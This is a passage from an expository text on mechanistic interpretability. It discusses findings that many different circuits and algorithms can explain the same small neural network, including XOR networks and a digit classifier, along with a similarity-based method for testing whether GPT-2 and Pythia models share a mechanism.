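Explanations based on a network's parts may not be unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit.

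Eighty-five circuits each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on its own. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logical operations that were consistent with the activations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold each intermediate value. They tested each match by patching the neurons and checking that the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful matches in total. Patching gives stronger evidence than probing, but here it supported two different algorithms for the same network.

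As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but going beyond four functions did not reduce them further.

Many explanations can fit XOR because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A regression transformer should narrow the options more. If researchers patched in a new weight vector, an explanation would have to predict a specific number for every query, so accidental matches would probably be rarer. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but argue that this needs to be demonstrated. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits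 in the last few layers alone.

They discuss several responses. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a very different algorithm. A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to show that anything it leaves out doesn't matter. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations as long as each one helps them to predict or control the network. This is often enough for someone who wants to know how a network will behave on new inputs. A further test can decide between explanations that make different predictions, and the choice doesn't affect the forecast when the predictions are always the same.

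To address the problem, Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an explanation, without trying to identify it. They create variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question. If the two networks work in the same way, their internal representations should be about as similar to each other as to those of their own variants.

Besides the hand-designed transformers described earlier, they tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had traced one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Consistent with those findings, the similarity scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

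For a behavioural fit, the same method could compare a trained transformer with one built to run the proposed estimator, although both would need to solve the same task. The method does not fully avoid the problem that Méloux and colleagues identified, because researchers must know which components they can safely change. These tests used circuits from earlier studies, and if a network has many valid circuits, choosing a different one could change the score.
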